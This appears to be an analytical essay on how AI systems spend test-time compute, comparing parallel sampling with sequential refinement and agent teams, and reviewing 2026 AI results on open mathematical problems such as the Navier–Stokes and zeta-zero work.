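Two strategies with the same spending limit may spend very different amounts. Yang and colleagues limited both strategies to four times the allowance for one answer and counted every call to the model, including calls for criticism and selection. The table shows the results for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 60 maths problems at peak prices, with a stronger model for comparison.

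| Strategy | Problems solved | Cost per problem (US cents) |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 76.7% | 5.1 |
| One answer, criticised and revised | 80.0% | 9.6 |
| Three answers, with the same model as judge | 86.7% | 17.6 |
| One answer from Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.0% | 10.3 |

Parallel sampling scored clearly higher than revision but cost nearly twice as much. Each extra cent added about 0.8 percentage points with parallel sampling and about 0.7 with revision, a difference too small to be meaningful on 60 problems. The stronger model scored higher than either method and cost less than the three answers and the judge, so on these problems the choice of model mattered more than the choice between parallel sampling and revision.

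In the same study, the results depended heavily on how the final answer was selected. On programming tasks, writing three programs and asking the model to choose one lowered average accuracy by 8.6 points compared with writing a single program. Keeping the first available program whenever the model failed to make a usable choice turned this loss into a gain of 3.6 points. Choosing the program that passed the most public examples did better still, with 453 correct submissions out of 500, compared with 376 for the original selection by the model.

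An agent may be unable to undo a flawed step. On 160 tasks in simulated apps, a review after every two steps reduced Flash's success rate from 48.7% to 34.4%. *Benchmark Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that long histories made agents unstable, and that agents often failed to choose the best of several parallel attempts.

Six connected chains also take about six times as long as six chains that write the same number of tokens but run at once. If each connected chain first rereads all the earlier ones in full, the model reads up to 61,440 extra tokens in Sharma and Chopra's six-chain setting, though these are cheaper than the tokens it writes. A comparison at equal cost would therefore favour separate attempts a little more than one that counts only written tokens. A comparison at equal waiting time would favour them far more, because only money limits how many can run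 at once.

### Merging parallel drafts

Several methods combine the two strategies. Madaan, Didolkar and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Thinking Tokens*, propose Parallel-Distill-Refine, which works in rounds:

1. The model writes several different drafts in parallel.
2. It distils them into a short set of notes of limited length.
3. It writes an improved answer with the notes in view, and this answer becomes the starting point for the next round.

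Suppose a round has eight drafts of 10,000 tokens each and the notes are limited to 2,000 tokens. The next answer then builds on 80,000 tokens of work, but the model reads at most 2,000 tokens of notes to write it. This avoids the very long histories that make ordinary sequential work use so much compute, but any idea missing from the notes is lost.

*Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* (2025) introduced a method in which a model starts by writing N independent answers. For each answer in the next round, the model reads K answers chosen at random from the current round and uses them to write a new one. After a fixed number of rounds, the method returns one of the last N answers at random. The experiments on attractors used 12 answers per round for five rounds, so the model wrote 60 answers in the time it takes to write five.

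The random choice spreads ideas quickly. With N = 12 and K = 4, an answer has less than a 1% chance of being left out of all 12 prompts in the next round, so even a right answer that appears only once will almost certainly be read. Wrong answers spread the same way, which probably helps explain why Recursive Self-Aggregation got stuck faster than the purely sequential methods in nearly every test. Between 61% and 89% of its runs were in an attractor within four rounds. With the mixed pool of models, it usually found right answers to more problems than either independent sampling or its single-model version.

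*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams of ten agents, which posted notes to a shared forum, clearly outperformed both isolated attempts and a single connected effort. The agents ran on Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, and had 12 hours for each of 12 tasks, which ranged from speeding up graphics-chip code to formalising a proof. An automatic scorer rated every submission.

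When Wang and colleagues split 100 agents into ten separate teams, the best team beat the best of 100 isolated agents on 10 of the 12 tasks and scored 27% higher on average. On the formal proof task, the best team scored 54.8 out of 100 and the best isolated agent scored 19.0. Ten teams also beat one team of 100 by 8% to 30% on all four tasks where the paper compared them.

Their explanation uses the average score μ of one attempt and its standard deviation σ, which measures how much scores vary between attempts. If scores follow a bell curve, the expected best of N attempts is

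$$\mu+\sigma a_N$$

where a_N is 0 for one attempt, about 1.5 for ten and about 2.5 for a hundred. Replacing 100 isolated agents with ten teams therefore costs about one standard deviation, if teams vary as much as single agents. Sharing notes can be worth much more than that. On a machine-learning task, the average team scored 79.0 and the average lone agent 52.1, a difference of 2.3 standard deviations. One team of 100 has no other team to be compared with, so it gains nothing from variation, and on these four tasks teams of 100 also scored lower on average than teams of 64.

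Giving a lone agent more time helped little. On the machine-learning task, extending its session from six hours to twelve raised the average score only from 52.0 to 52.7. Two agents that shared notes for six hours used the same number of agent-hours and raised it by 5.4 points. Building on earlier results thus worked best when several agents did it together.

### Agents and human experts

METR's RE-Bench (2024) compared AI agents with human experts on AI research tasks as their budgets grew. According to METR (2026), the agents did better on small budgets and the people did better on large ones. PaperBench, a 2025 test of AI research, also showed a crossover. The research organisation Forethought reports that AI systems can beat experts at some AI research tasks with a two-hour limit, but people do better as the time increases. In a July 2026 review of ways to measure ability, METR (2026)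 still described agents' performance as levelling off sooner than people's on most tasks.

It is tempting to conclude that people pull ahead because they build on their own results and agents don't. But Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, show that the same curves can arise when nobody builds on anything. In their model, the possible improvements are apples on a tree. An agent picks quickly but can reach only the lower branches, whereas a person picks slowly and can reach them all. If the agent can reach a share λ of the apples, and a person and an agent find apples at rates r_H and r_A, then after x hours of work

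$$\text{person's share}=1-e^{-r_Hx},\qquad \text{agent's share}=\lambda\left(1-e^{-r_Ax}\right)$$

Suppose the agent can reach only 30% of the apples but works twenty times as fast as the person, at a rate of 0.2 per hour compared with 0.01. After two hours, the agent has picked 10% of the apples and the person 2%. After about 36 hours, both have picked 30%. After 100 hours, the person has picked 63%, while the agent still has 30%. Adding a second agent hardly helps, because both agents reach the same branches. Independent sampling has the same limit when p is zero for some problems.

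In this model, finding one apple never makes another easier to find, which Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge is unrealistic. So a crossing shows that people's returns last longer than agents', but not whether this is because people accumulate results or because they start with better ideas.

METR's later test used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as quickly as possible. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors reduced the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR estimates this took roughly 1,650 hours of work worth $250,000. Each recent 1% improvement cost people about $2,500, a figure that had stayed surprisingly stable.

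METR then let agents spend up to $10,000 each over five days, starting from a training-speed record set in March 2026. Many apparent gains were noise, so METR reran the agents' solutions. In the reruns, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 showed no improvement, GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster, and Claude Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5% faster. The contest's maintainer estimated that about 70% of the agents' ideas were good enough to merge, but described the changes as mostly "fiddling with knobs".

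The point at which people become the better investment depends heavily on how much their work costs:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain (US dollars) | Crossing for Opus 4.8 | Crossing for GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 120 | 160 |
| 2,500 | 3,300 | 2,300 |
| 10,000 | 14,400 | 9,400 |

METR's agents probably wasted money, since experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks cheaper experiments would not much change where the curves cross, because the curves had largely flattened. However, The Decoder points out that the test left out models that were new at the time, such as Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5. The results come from a generation of models that has since been replaced.

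### From hours to years

These studies cover work much shorter than a year of full-time work, which is about 2,000 hours. Wang and colleagues' agents worked for 12 hours and METR's for up to five days. The tasks in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which included RE-Bench, took people at most 16 hours. The maths results come from efforts lasting minutes.

If the NanoGPT trends continued, people would pull far ahead of the newer agents. The agents gained a roughly constant amount each time their spending doubled, while people gained a roughly constant amount per dollar. With 100 times the budget, the agents would get the gains from fewer than seven more doublings, while people would get 100 times their original gain. But METR doubts that human returns would stay so steady over a much wider range of spending, and small changes in the shape of either curve would make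 a large difference over years.

Some features of the experiments also make long efforts look worse than they are. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, examined 289 software and security tasks and found that those that take people longer also need more tokens. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and an agent that ran out of tokens can appear to lack the ability to finish. People and agents also plan differently if they know how long they have. METR notes that someone who expects to work for a week will use a different strategy from someone who expects to work for a day. A person eight hours into a month-long project may score low because she has spent the day reading.

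When humans and AI agents are compared on long tasks, the human result is rarely one person's work. The NanoGPT record came from 38 contributors who built on each other's published code, and ten of them produced 90% of the speed-up. The work took 1,650 hours in total, less than one person's working year, spread over two calendar years. A team of agents with a shared forum would be a closer match for this group than a lone agent.

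Results that rely on steady progress are the hardest to extend. Nearly all these agent tasks have a score that can rise a little at a time, and METR warns that its method works poorly where progress consists of occasional breakthroughs after months of effort. A mathematician who proves a conjecture after three years may have had no partial result after two, and until then her progress would have looked the same as that of someone who was never going to succeed.

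## What have single unguided attempts solved across many open problems?

Nobody knows beforehand how long the search for a proof will take, but AI companies have still made progress on open mathematical problems at low cost by trying thousands of them and keeping the successes. The odds of success are different when making thousands of attempts at one problem, although people often cite results from the first approach as evidence about the second.

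### The release of October 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), almost every result came from a single agent given a single prompt, whereas 10,000 agents had worked on the Navier–Stokes problem a month earlier. The average result took computing equivalent to roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a version of OpenAI's chatbot that uses extra computing, according to the company's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

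Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) broke the release down into categories four days later in *On mass-produced math*. The categories in the table overlap, and the numbers in the first three rows are calculated from their percentages.

| Results | Share of the 372 | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Problem fully solved | 63% | about 234 |
| Special cases solved | 27% | about 100 |
| Complete formal proof in Lean | 42% | about 156 |
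| Counterexample | 21% | 78 |
| Proof needed repairs | 4% | 14 |
| Proof withdrawn | 1% | 3 |

The three withdrawals came within a day of the release, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Three is a small number for a selection made from 4,000 problems. If OpenAI's checks had accepted a wrong proof for 1% of the roughly 3,600 problems the model failed to solve, the release would have contained about 36 false results. More errors may have come to light since. Even a complete formal proof doesn't rule them out, because the formal statement may not match the original problem, and nobody had yet confirmed that the statements matched when Leech and colleagues wrote.

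At least one result, a theorem about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, came from a different procedure. Leech and colleagues take OpenAI's remark about it to mean that it needed far more than three hours of computing.

Another result raises doubts about how separate the attempts were. Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers asks whether any algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, if the equation has a solution in fractions. The model's answer is no, and its 62-page proof depends on two other new theorems from the same release. Perhaps the agent proved all three in one session and OpenAI published them separately. But if the agent received the two theorems from other sessions, the proof built on earlier work, even if each session had only one agent and one prompt.

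### What a success costs

The average of three hours covers only the successes. The model produced 372 results from about 4,000 problems, or about one for every eleven problems it tried. If failures used as much computing as successes, then counting the failures, each result took about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro, and each fully solved problem took about 51 hours.

Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that three hours of Pro costs between $100 and $1,000. At that rate, each result would cost between $1,100 and $11,000, and the whole project between $400,000 and $4 million. Even $4 million is cheap for 234 solved problems, since a mathematician's annual salary can be several times the $11,000 upper estimate for one result.

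Failed runs may well have taken longer than successful ones, because an agent that finds a proof can stop, while one that doesn't may continue until it reaches a limit. If each failure used ten hours, for example, a result would take about 100 hours. OpenAI's announcement doesn't include the average time for failures or the number of times the model tried each problem. A result can come from one agent and one prompt and still be the best of several runs. With four runs per problem, the 32 hours would become about 129.

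OpenAI published the prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. For the other 362, outsiders can read the proof but can't see how many approaches the agent abandoned before finding it.

### Fifty problems or fifty tries

The model got results on 9.3% of the problems. As with benchmarks, that figure alone can't show whether the model has a 9.3% chance of solving each problem in any session or always solves the same 9.3%.

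The table shows the chance of getting at least one result from 50 sessions on problems picked at random from the list.

| Use of 50 sessions | Every problem has a 9.3% chance | The model always solves the same 9.3% |
|---|---|---|
| One session on each of 50 problems | 99% | 99% |
| Fifty sessions on one problem | 99% | 9% |

Trying many different problems works equally well in both cases, because it doesn't matter which one gets solved. That is enough for a company that wants to show what its model can do, or for a field that would welcome any new theorem. But a mathematician who cares about one particular problem needs the second row, and the October release provides almost no evidence about it. The earlier results on benchmarks and METR's tasks suggest something between the two extremes, with a large group of problems on which retrying is close to useless.

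The supply of problems also shrinks. Terence Tao wrote that AI users are mining good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion" (quoted in Willison, 9 September 2026). He was worried about the health of the field, but depletion affects success rates too. Each pass removes the problems that are easiest for the current model, so the same model will do worse on the rest.

### From Erdős problems to the ten advances

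AI systems made their first well-known progress on open problems with those of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who left more than a thousand. The mathematician Thomas Bloom collected them on a website, hoping that modern techniques, many unknown to Erdős, would clear away the more obscure problems and leave a core of difficult ones (Quanta Magazine, 2026). Erdős had worded some of the problems ambiguously, so Bloom had to work out the most sensible version.

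Between January 2024 and August 2025, before AI played much of a part, 111 problems on the list of Erdős problems went from "open" to "solved". Some had been solved years earlier and stayed "open" only until somebody noticed the solution. An AI system that can search a large literature is well suited to finding such solutions, but they also made some early AI successes look better than they were. In October 2025, OpenAI researchers announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to several Erdős problems, but those solutions were already in published papers.

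The unit-distance problem, which Erdős posed in 1946, was much better known. The problem is to find how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when n points lie in a plane. Erdős conjectured that this number grows only slightly faster than n. On 20 May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved this with an infinite family of arrangements in which the number of pairs grows like n^(1+δ) for a fixed δ above zero, as noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the model was general-purpose and that OpenAI had been testing it on a collection of Erdős problems, of which this was the one it solved.

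OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, released at the start of August, covers ten problems on whose main result no one had made progress for at least a decade. The results include the first construction of a "non-sofic" group, which settled a central question in group theory, and new limits on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then wrote a formal proof of each result.

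Reports of the cost differ by a factor of ten. Willison (2026) took it to be under $2,000 per problem. OpenAI's post gives roughly $2,000 as the cost of all the tokens used to solve "these problems", which most naturally means about $200 each. Harvey (2026), in *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, also treats the figure as the total for the successful solutions.

Willison noted that OpenAI had not disclosed how much it spent on problems it failed to solve. The Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on a rumour that the company had tried about 500 problems, which would be a success rate of 2%. The newsletter Understanding AI guessed that the rate was at most 1% to 5%, and added that, according to Noam Brown of OpenAI, the failures included the Millennium Prize Problems. If the rumour is right and failures cost as much as successes, the ten results cost about $100,000 in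 total, or $10,000 each, which is within the range for October.

### Success rates depend on the list

Some projects have published how many problems they tried.

| Problems and system | Date in 2026 | Tried | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Proof, OpenAI's entry | February | 10 | at least 5 | 50% |
| Erdős problems, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus | May | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| Conjectures about integer sequences, AlphaProof Nexus | May | 492 | 44 | 9% |
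| FrontierMath open problems, any AI system | by August | 50 | 3 | 6% |
| OpenAI's October release | October | about 4,000 | 372, some only in part | 9% |

The lists differ too much for these rows to show a trend. First Proof is a set of research problems that mathematicians had solved but whose solutions they had not yet published, so each was known to have a proof that people could find. OpenAI made ten attempts, with some manual interaction with the models, and judged at least five likely to be correct. It had also expected a sixth to be correct, but changed its mind after experts reviewed it. Johnson reports in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* that in the second round, at least one of four AI systems earned a passing grade on seven of the ten problems.

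A company can greatly change its success rate by choosing which problems to attempt. AlphaProof Nexus solved 2.5% of one list of problems and 9% of another in the same project. The choice of problems probably also explains a discrepancy in OpenAI's own figures, where Leech and colleagues contrast a 9% rate with 45% from an earlier announcement.

FrontierMath's open problems are the closest to a fixed benchmark, because the research organisation Epoch AI chose them and runs the models itself. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) specifies four attempts per problem, each with up to a million tokens of output. Understanding AI noted that the three problems solved by August were among the less interesting ones. That fitted most people's belief at the time that AI was solving easy problems that mathematicians had neglected.

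### What kind of problem falls?

In the summer of 2026, AI seemed to be especially good at finding counterexamples. Besides the unit-distance result, The Algorithmic Bridge lists two from the last days of July. One refuted the 30-year-old Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture about routing flows through a network, and the other refuted a 153-year-old conjecture by the physicist James Clerk Maxwell. The search for counterexamples would suit parallel sampling well, because one can propose and test thousands of candidates and need only one that works, whereas a general proof has to cover every case.

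The later counts don't support this. Only 78 of the 372 October results are counterexamples. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) analysed the 300 open problems that papers mention most often and found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of what people had settled over the previous decade.

The distinction is also a poor measure of how much searching a result took. Erdős's conjecture is about growth as n increases without limit, so no single arrangement of points could have refuted it. For a counterexample, the model had to find an infinite family of arrangements and prove that every member behaves as claimed.

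Neglect doesn't explain much of this success either. Of the 100 most-mentioned problems, djbinder counts 32 as resolved within six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. Before 2026, the most in any one year was four. Some of the 32 took far more than one session. A mathematician at Anthropic, for instance, resolved the Riemann hypothesis in November while working with the company's internal models. The count is good evidence that AI can solve problems people care about, but weaker evidence about what a single unguided attempt can do.

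The October release allows a more direct check. Leech and colleagues report that it covers 90 of the 500 problems that AI systems rank as the most important in mathematics. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many of the 500 were on its list of 4,000. If all of them were, the model made progress on 18% of them and on about 8% of the other 3,500. If fewer were, the gap is wider. So the model made progress on prominent problems at least twice as often as on the rest.

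OpenAI may have spent extra effort on the prominent problems, as it did for the zeta function. Fame could also plausibly help because a famous problem has a precise statement and decades of published partial results, which give a model trained on them much more to build on than an obscure problem, where the only text may be the paragraph that posed it.

### Short proofs and known methods

A better version of the sceptical view is that AI solves problems whose solutions are short or combine known methods in a way nobody happened to try. These problems need one unlikely idea, so many separate attempts suit them well.

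The written proofs are long. noze counts 249 pages for the ten August advances, an average of about 25 each, and the zeta-function paper is 199 pages long. But a long proof may rest on one key idea, as with the 200 routine steps discussed earlier, so its page count doesn't show whether the search for it was long.

There is good evidence that some solutions combine existing methods. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) includes a comment from the mathematician Roman Sauer, whose favourite trick is to replace a geometric space with a related object from a different field. Sauer had used the trick in a recent paper, and he found it in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". According to Leech and colleagues, the zeta-function paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, although it also proves a new result.

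Suppose mathematics has 1,000 standard techniques (an invented figure), which form about 500,000 pairs. A specialist who knows 30 of them can try only 435 pairs, so most are out of any one person's reach. A model that knows all 1,000 has a huge advantage, but with 20 million tokens it could use only 40 on each pair, or about two sentences. Even if it uses only known methods, it can't search mechanically through every pair, so it has to guess well which few deserve a serious try.

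The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, also in the October release, is hard to describe as a combination. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, computing even a slightly better approximation than the standard one is infeasible. Dana Moshkovitz, who has worked on the conjecture for much of her career, read the proof on the night it appeared. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quotes her first reactions in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). She said the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", and the code is neither of the two that specialists normally use. She also found the paper almost impossible to read without help from AI. These were first impressions, and Aaronson wrote at the time that people had understood hardly any of the proofs, so the ideas may turn out to be related to familiar ones after further study.

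Some problems probably survived because mathematicians believed the wrong answer. In 2007, Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg posed the unitary synthesis problem, which asks whether a quantum computer could carry out any operation efficiently if it had access to a suitable table of yes-or-no answers. OpenAI's model proved that it could, the opposite of what most experts had expected. Erdős's unit-distance conjecture turned out to be false. People who are confident that a statement is true rarely spend years trying to refute it. A new session starts with no reputation at stake, and trying both to prove and to refute the statement takes only a few more hours. This advantage of fresh attempts over long ones has little to do with the number of attempts.

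None of these explanations has been properly tested, because that requires data on the failed attempts. If the 3,600 unsolved problems were as famous, as old and as open to known methods as the solved ones, these features would not explain much. In its announcement, OpenAI promised statistics on the number of problems attempted, but a list of the problems, with the point at which each attempt got stuck, would be more useful.

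### Is three hours short?

Models write quickly, so a three-hour session can contain far more thinking than a person could do in that time, though still far less than the decades people had spent on some of these problems. Leech and colleagues estimate that three hours of ChatGPT Pro uses very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens. For the Navier–Stokes work, Dwarkesh Patel equated 130 billion tokens with 4,000 years of one person's thinking, or about 32 million tokens a year. At that rate, a session is equivalent to between eleven days and seven months of full-time thought.

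Each session has depth, because the agent can try an approach, find the flaw and use what it learned in the next approach. The breadth is in the list of 4,000 problems. The October results therefore show that a few hours of connected machine work can replace years of human work on some problems, which is different from showing that many short machine attempts can replace a long one.

This reading assumes that the session was one connected effort, but a product that looks like a single model to its user may run several. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* describes Grok 4 Heavy, an xAI system that runs several agents in parallel and compares their outputs. OpenAI's announcement uses ChatGPT Pro only as a unit of computing, and doesn't explain whether Pro or the internal model works similarly.

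The token estimates are weak evidence of how many streams of text ran at once. A million tokens in three hours is about 93 per second, which one stream can produce. Twenty million is about 1,850 per second, far faster than large models usually write, so the upper estimate would suggest ten or more streams at once.

How to interpret the 9.3% success rate depends on whether each session included hidden parallel work. If a session consisted of 20 independent streams, each with the same chance of success on every problem, a 0.5% chance per stream would be enough to produce that rate. The release would then be an example of repeated sampling on each problem, and the longest connected stretch of work would be perhaps a million tokens. If each session was a single stream, the release sampled only across problems.

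OpenAI could separate the two effects by rerunning the model on the problems it failed to solve. It could give each problem ten new three-hour sessions and a single thirty-hour session, then count how many problems each method solved that the other did not. The October announcement does not include this comparison.

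## When many agents solve one famous problem, is that breadth or depth?

Four large AI efforts in 2026 each focused on one famous problem. In all four, later work built on earlier results, so none was independent sampling. They differed in how much of the work ran separately, how workers shared results, and how much the agents drew on the work of earlier mathematicians.

| Effort | Time on the clock | Workers | What carried results forward |
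|---|---|---|---|
| Bound on the zeta zeros (August) | 38 hours | About 60 subagents and a coordinator | The coordinator's written briefs |
| Navier–Stokes (September) | 88 hours | About 10,000 agents in the successful group | Messages within groups, summaries between groups |
| Riemann hypothesis (October and November) | 41 days | One mathematician and Claude | The mathematician |
| Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean (August) | 11 days | Dozens of agents | A shared graph of theorems |

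### Claude's bound on the zeta zeros

The zeros of the Riemann zeta function, the inputs where it equals zero, determine how the prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, states that all the zeros that matter for the primes lie on one vertical line. Mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of them. In August, Anthropic's model Claude raised the figure to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* quotes the Oxford mathematician James Maynard, who thought the problem had needed "a new real idea" and that this result seemed to provide one. He saw no route from it to a proof of the hypothesis.

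Claude's first session was close to pure breadth. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Claude generated and tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found*, which Claude wrote from the run logs, adds that the session used about 1,000 short-lived agents and left a list of 106 ideas that had passed its own tests. On a second look, each was a known theorem, a statement equivalent to the hypothesis, a finite numerical check or nearly a tautology.

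About ten days later, Sumner told Claude to resume. This time one instance of Claude acted as coordinator and launched 60 subagents, of which 58 ran. Each subagent received a written brief and a list of files to read, often including earlier reports. It could not see the other subagents, or the coordinator's conversation with Sumner. When it finished, the coordinator read its final message and decided what to launch next. The logs show what the 60 turned out to be for:

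| Role | Subagents |
|---|---|
| Developed the key ideas | 2 |
| Tried to make progress, with nothing that the paper used | 30 |
| Helped the paper, but not the main line of the proof | 6 |
| Produced other results and tools | 7 |
| Checked claims | 13 |
| Wrote the paper or searched the literature | 2 |

Anthropic's post credits 13 subagents with contributing ideas to the two that developed the key ones. That figure seems to add the six and the seven in the table, and it is generous. The first of the two key subagents was instructed to read three earlier reports, but only one of them supplied its starting point.

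That report came from a subagent labelled R4, which had tried to construct an object whose existence would prove the hypothesis. R4 failed, but it found that a quantity that should never be negative was negative on a fifth to two fifths of the stretch it examined. The coordinator did nothing with this for twelve hours, until Sumner asked for more ideas and it launched four new approaches. One of them used R4's obstruction as a tool. Mathematicians can compute a certain quadratic form from either the zeros or the primes. If every pair of zeros off the line gave this form one negative direction, a limit on the number of negative directions would also limit the number of zeros off the line.

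The subagent that received this brief, E2, worked for about three and a half hours. Its transcript, Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found*, shows that after 50 minutes it had concluded that the plan was useless, because there were no negative directions in any range it could compute. An hour and a half later, it reversed the plan and counted positive directions instead. Each zero on the line contributes at most one positive direction, and so does each *pair* of zeros off the line. Let N be the total number of zeros in some range, N₀ the number on the line and n₊ the number of positive directions. There are (N − N₀)/2 pairs off the line, so

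$$n_+ \le N_0+\frac{N-N_0}{2},\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad N_0\ge 2n_+-N$$

This version ignores zeros that coincide. E2 argued from the primes alone that n₊ is at least about three quarters of N, which puts at least half of the zeros on the line.

The coordinator thought this was probably wrong and sent it to three referee subagents, which could not read one another's reports. All three found the argument sound, though one found a gap in the write-up and proposed a repair, which a fourth referee made rigorous. Sumner then asked Claude to improve the result to two thirds. The coordinator identified two possible routes and briefed one subagent on each. One improved the figure only from 50% to 50.66%. The other, E2-pairs, took about three hours to find a new inequality with a five-line proof. It crashed four minutes after writing the proof to disk. The coordinator found the file, checked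 the proof and restarted the subagent, which finished the argument for two thirds in eleven minutes. A constant from the less successful route then raised the result to 67.2%.

The subagents were isolated from one another, but E2 started from R4's failure and E2-pairs started from E2's success. This is depth in the sense that later subagents built on earlier results, although no subagent on the main line worked for more than a few hours. The isolation may also have helped. The coordinator wrongly predicted how to make progress at both key steps, and both subagents succeeded by departing from their briefs.

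In the first session, about 1,000 mostly separate agents produced nothing that the final argument used, while in the second, 60 agents with a coordinator produced a theorem. Coordination may not explain the difference, because each session happened only once and they differed in other ways. The agents in the second session worked for longer, and they had the first session's list of dead ends, which the coordinator used to avoid repeating them. A few entries on that list also described the problem in terms close to E2's, and we can't tell from the logs whether reading them prompted the coordinator's idea.

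The main line was also fairly short. At three points the coordinator launched several subagents at once and one of them proved useful. R4 was one of five, E2 one of four and E2-pairs one of two. Choosing one at random each time would pick all three useful subagents once in 40 tries on average. If those choices were the only uncertainty, a few hundred separate efforts would almost certainly have found the result, provided each lasted long enough to go through all three stages. The number needed could be far higher, since nobody knows how often a second E2 with the same brief would have had the same idea.

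The subagents also relied heavily on earlier work. E2's evidence from the primes rests on a theorem that Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh had published a few years earlier, which lets mathematicians use a technique from 1973 without assuming the Riemann hypothesis. E2 had no internet access, so it recalled the theorem from memory. The referees then found the paper and confirmed that it contained what E2 needed.

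### Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Millennium Prize problem asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time. In OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company describes how its agents found that the speed can become infinite, even when any outside force on the fluid is smooth. The work went roughly as follows:

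1. On 1 September, OpenAI started groups of agents on all the open Millennium problems and some easier ones. Agents could send messages within their group. Some groups received versions of the Navier–Stokes question that called for a proof of smoothness, and others received versions that called for a breakdown.
2. Nearly 100 agents worked together for about 50 hours and solved one of the easier problems. They showed that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, can break down with no outside force.
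3. OpenAI decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target. It moved agents over from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution.
4. It encouraged the groups to try different approaches. After some time it used Codex, its coding agent, to collect the most useful findings from each group and put them into new prompts.
5. On 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started, a group of about 10,000 had a proof. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check it in Lean.

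OpenAI also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model partway through.

Breadth and depth both contributed to this, at different levels. Agents shared findings within their group, but the groups worked separately at first, which kept them from all settling on the same approach. The Euler solution and the merged findings then carried results from one group to another, and OpenAI's staff decided where to send the agents. In the small shared-forum experiments described earlier, separate teams also did better than one big team, though OpenAI went further by merging the teams' findings.

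The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes. If 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, each would have written 13 million tokens, or 41 per second, and sent a message about every 20 minutes. These are rough averages, since many agents joined late. The agents wrote about 48,000 tokens for every message they sent, which suggests that they did most of their thinking separately. Probably no agent read every message. If messages averaged 100 tokens (an invented figure), an agent would have had to read about 20 times as much as it wrote to get through them all.

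The 88 hours also limit how deep the work could have been. Most of the 4,000 years of thinking in Dwarkesh Patel's estimate ran in parallel. At 100 tokens per second, a single line of reasoning passed from agent to agent without a pause would reach only 32 million tokens in that time, or about one year of thought by the same estimate. OpenAI's internal model may have run at a different speed, and tokens are a crude measure of human thinking, but the longest connected chain was probably still thousands of times shorter than the total. The work left on Navier–Stokes in September 2026 did not need decades of sequential thought.

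Much of the earlier work had come from two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and his former doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, most researchers had taken a computer-assisted approach since 2013, when Thomas Hou and Guo Luo used simulations to find a likely breakdown of the Euler equations in a cylinder. Martínez-Zoroa developed a method that doesn't use computers in his 2021 dissertation. It builds an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution of the equations, and combines them into a new solution that breaks down.

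The difficulty was keeping the outside force smooth. Each layer needs only a smooth force, but infinitely many smooth forces can add up to one that isn't. As a simplified example, suppose each layer needs a force that is half as strong as the last and varies over a quarter of the distance. The strengths add up to a finite total, but each new force is twice as steep as the one before, so the steepness of the total has no limit. By 2023, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had constructed a breakdown of the Euler equations with a rough force. The prize problem requires a smooth force, and OpenAI's agents were the first to construct a breakdown of Navier–Stokes with one.

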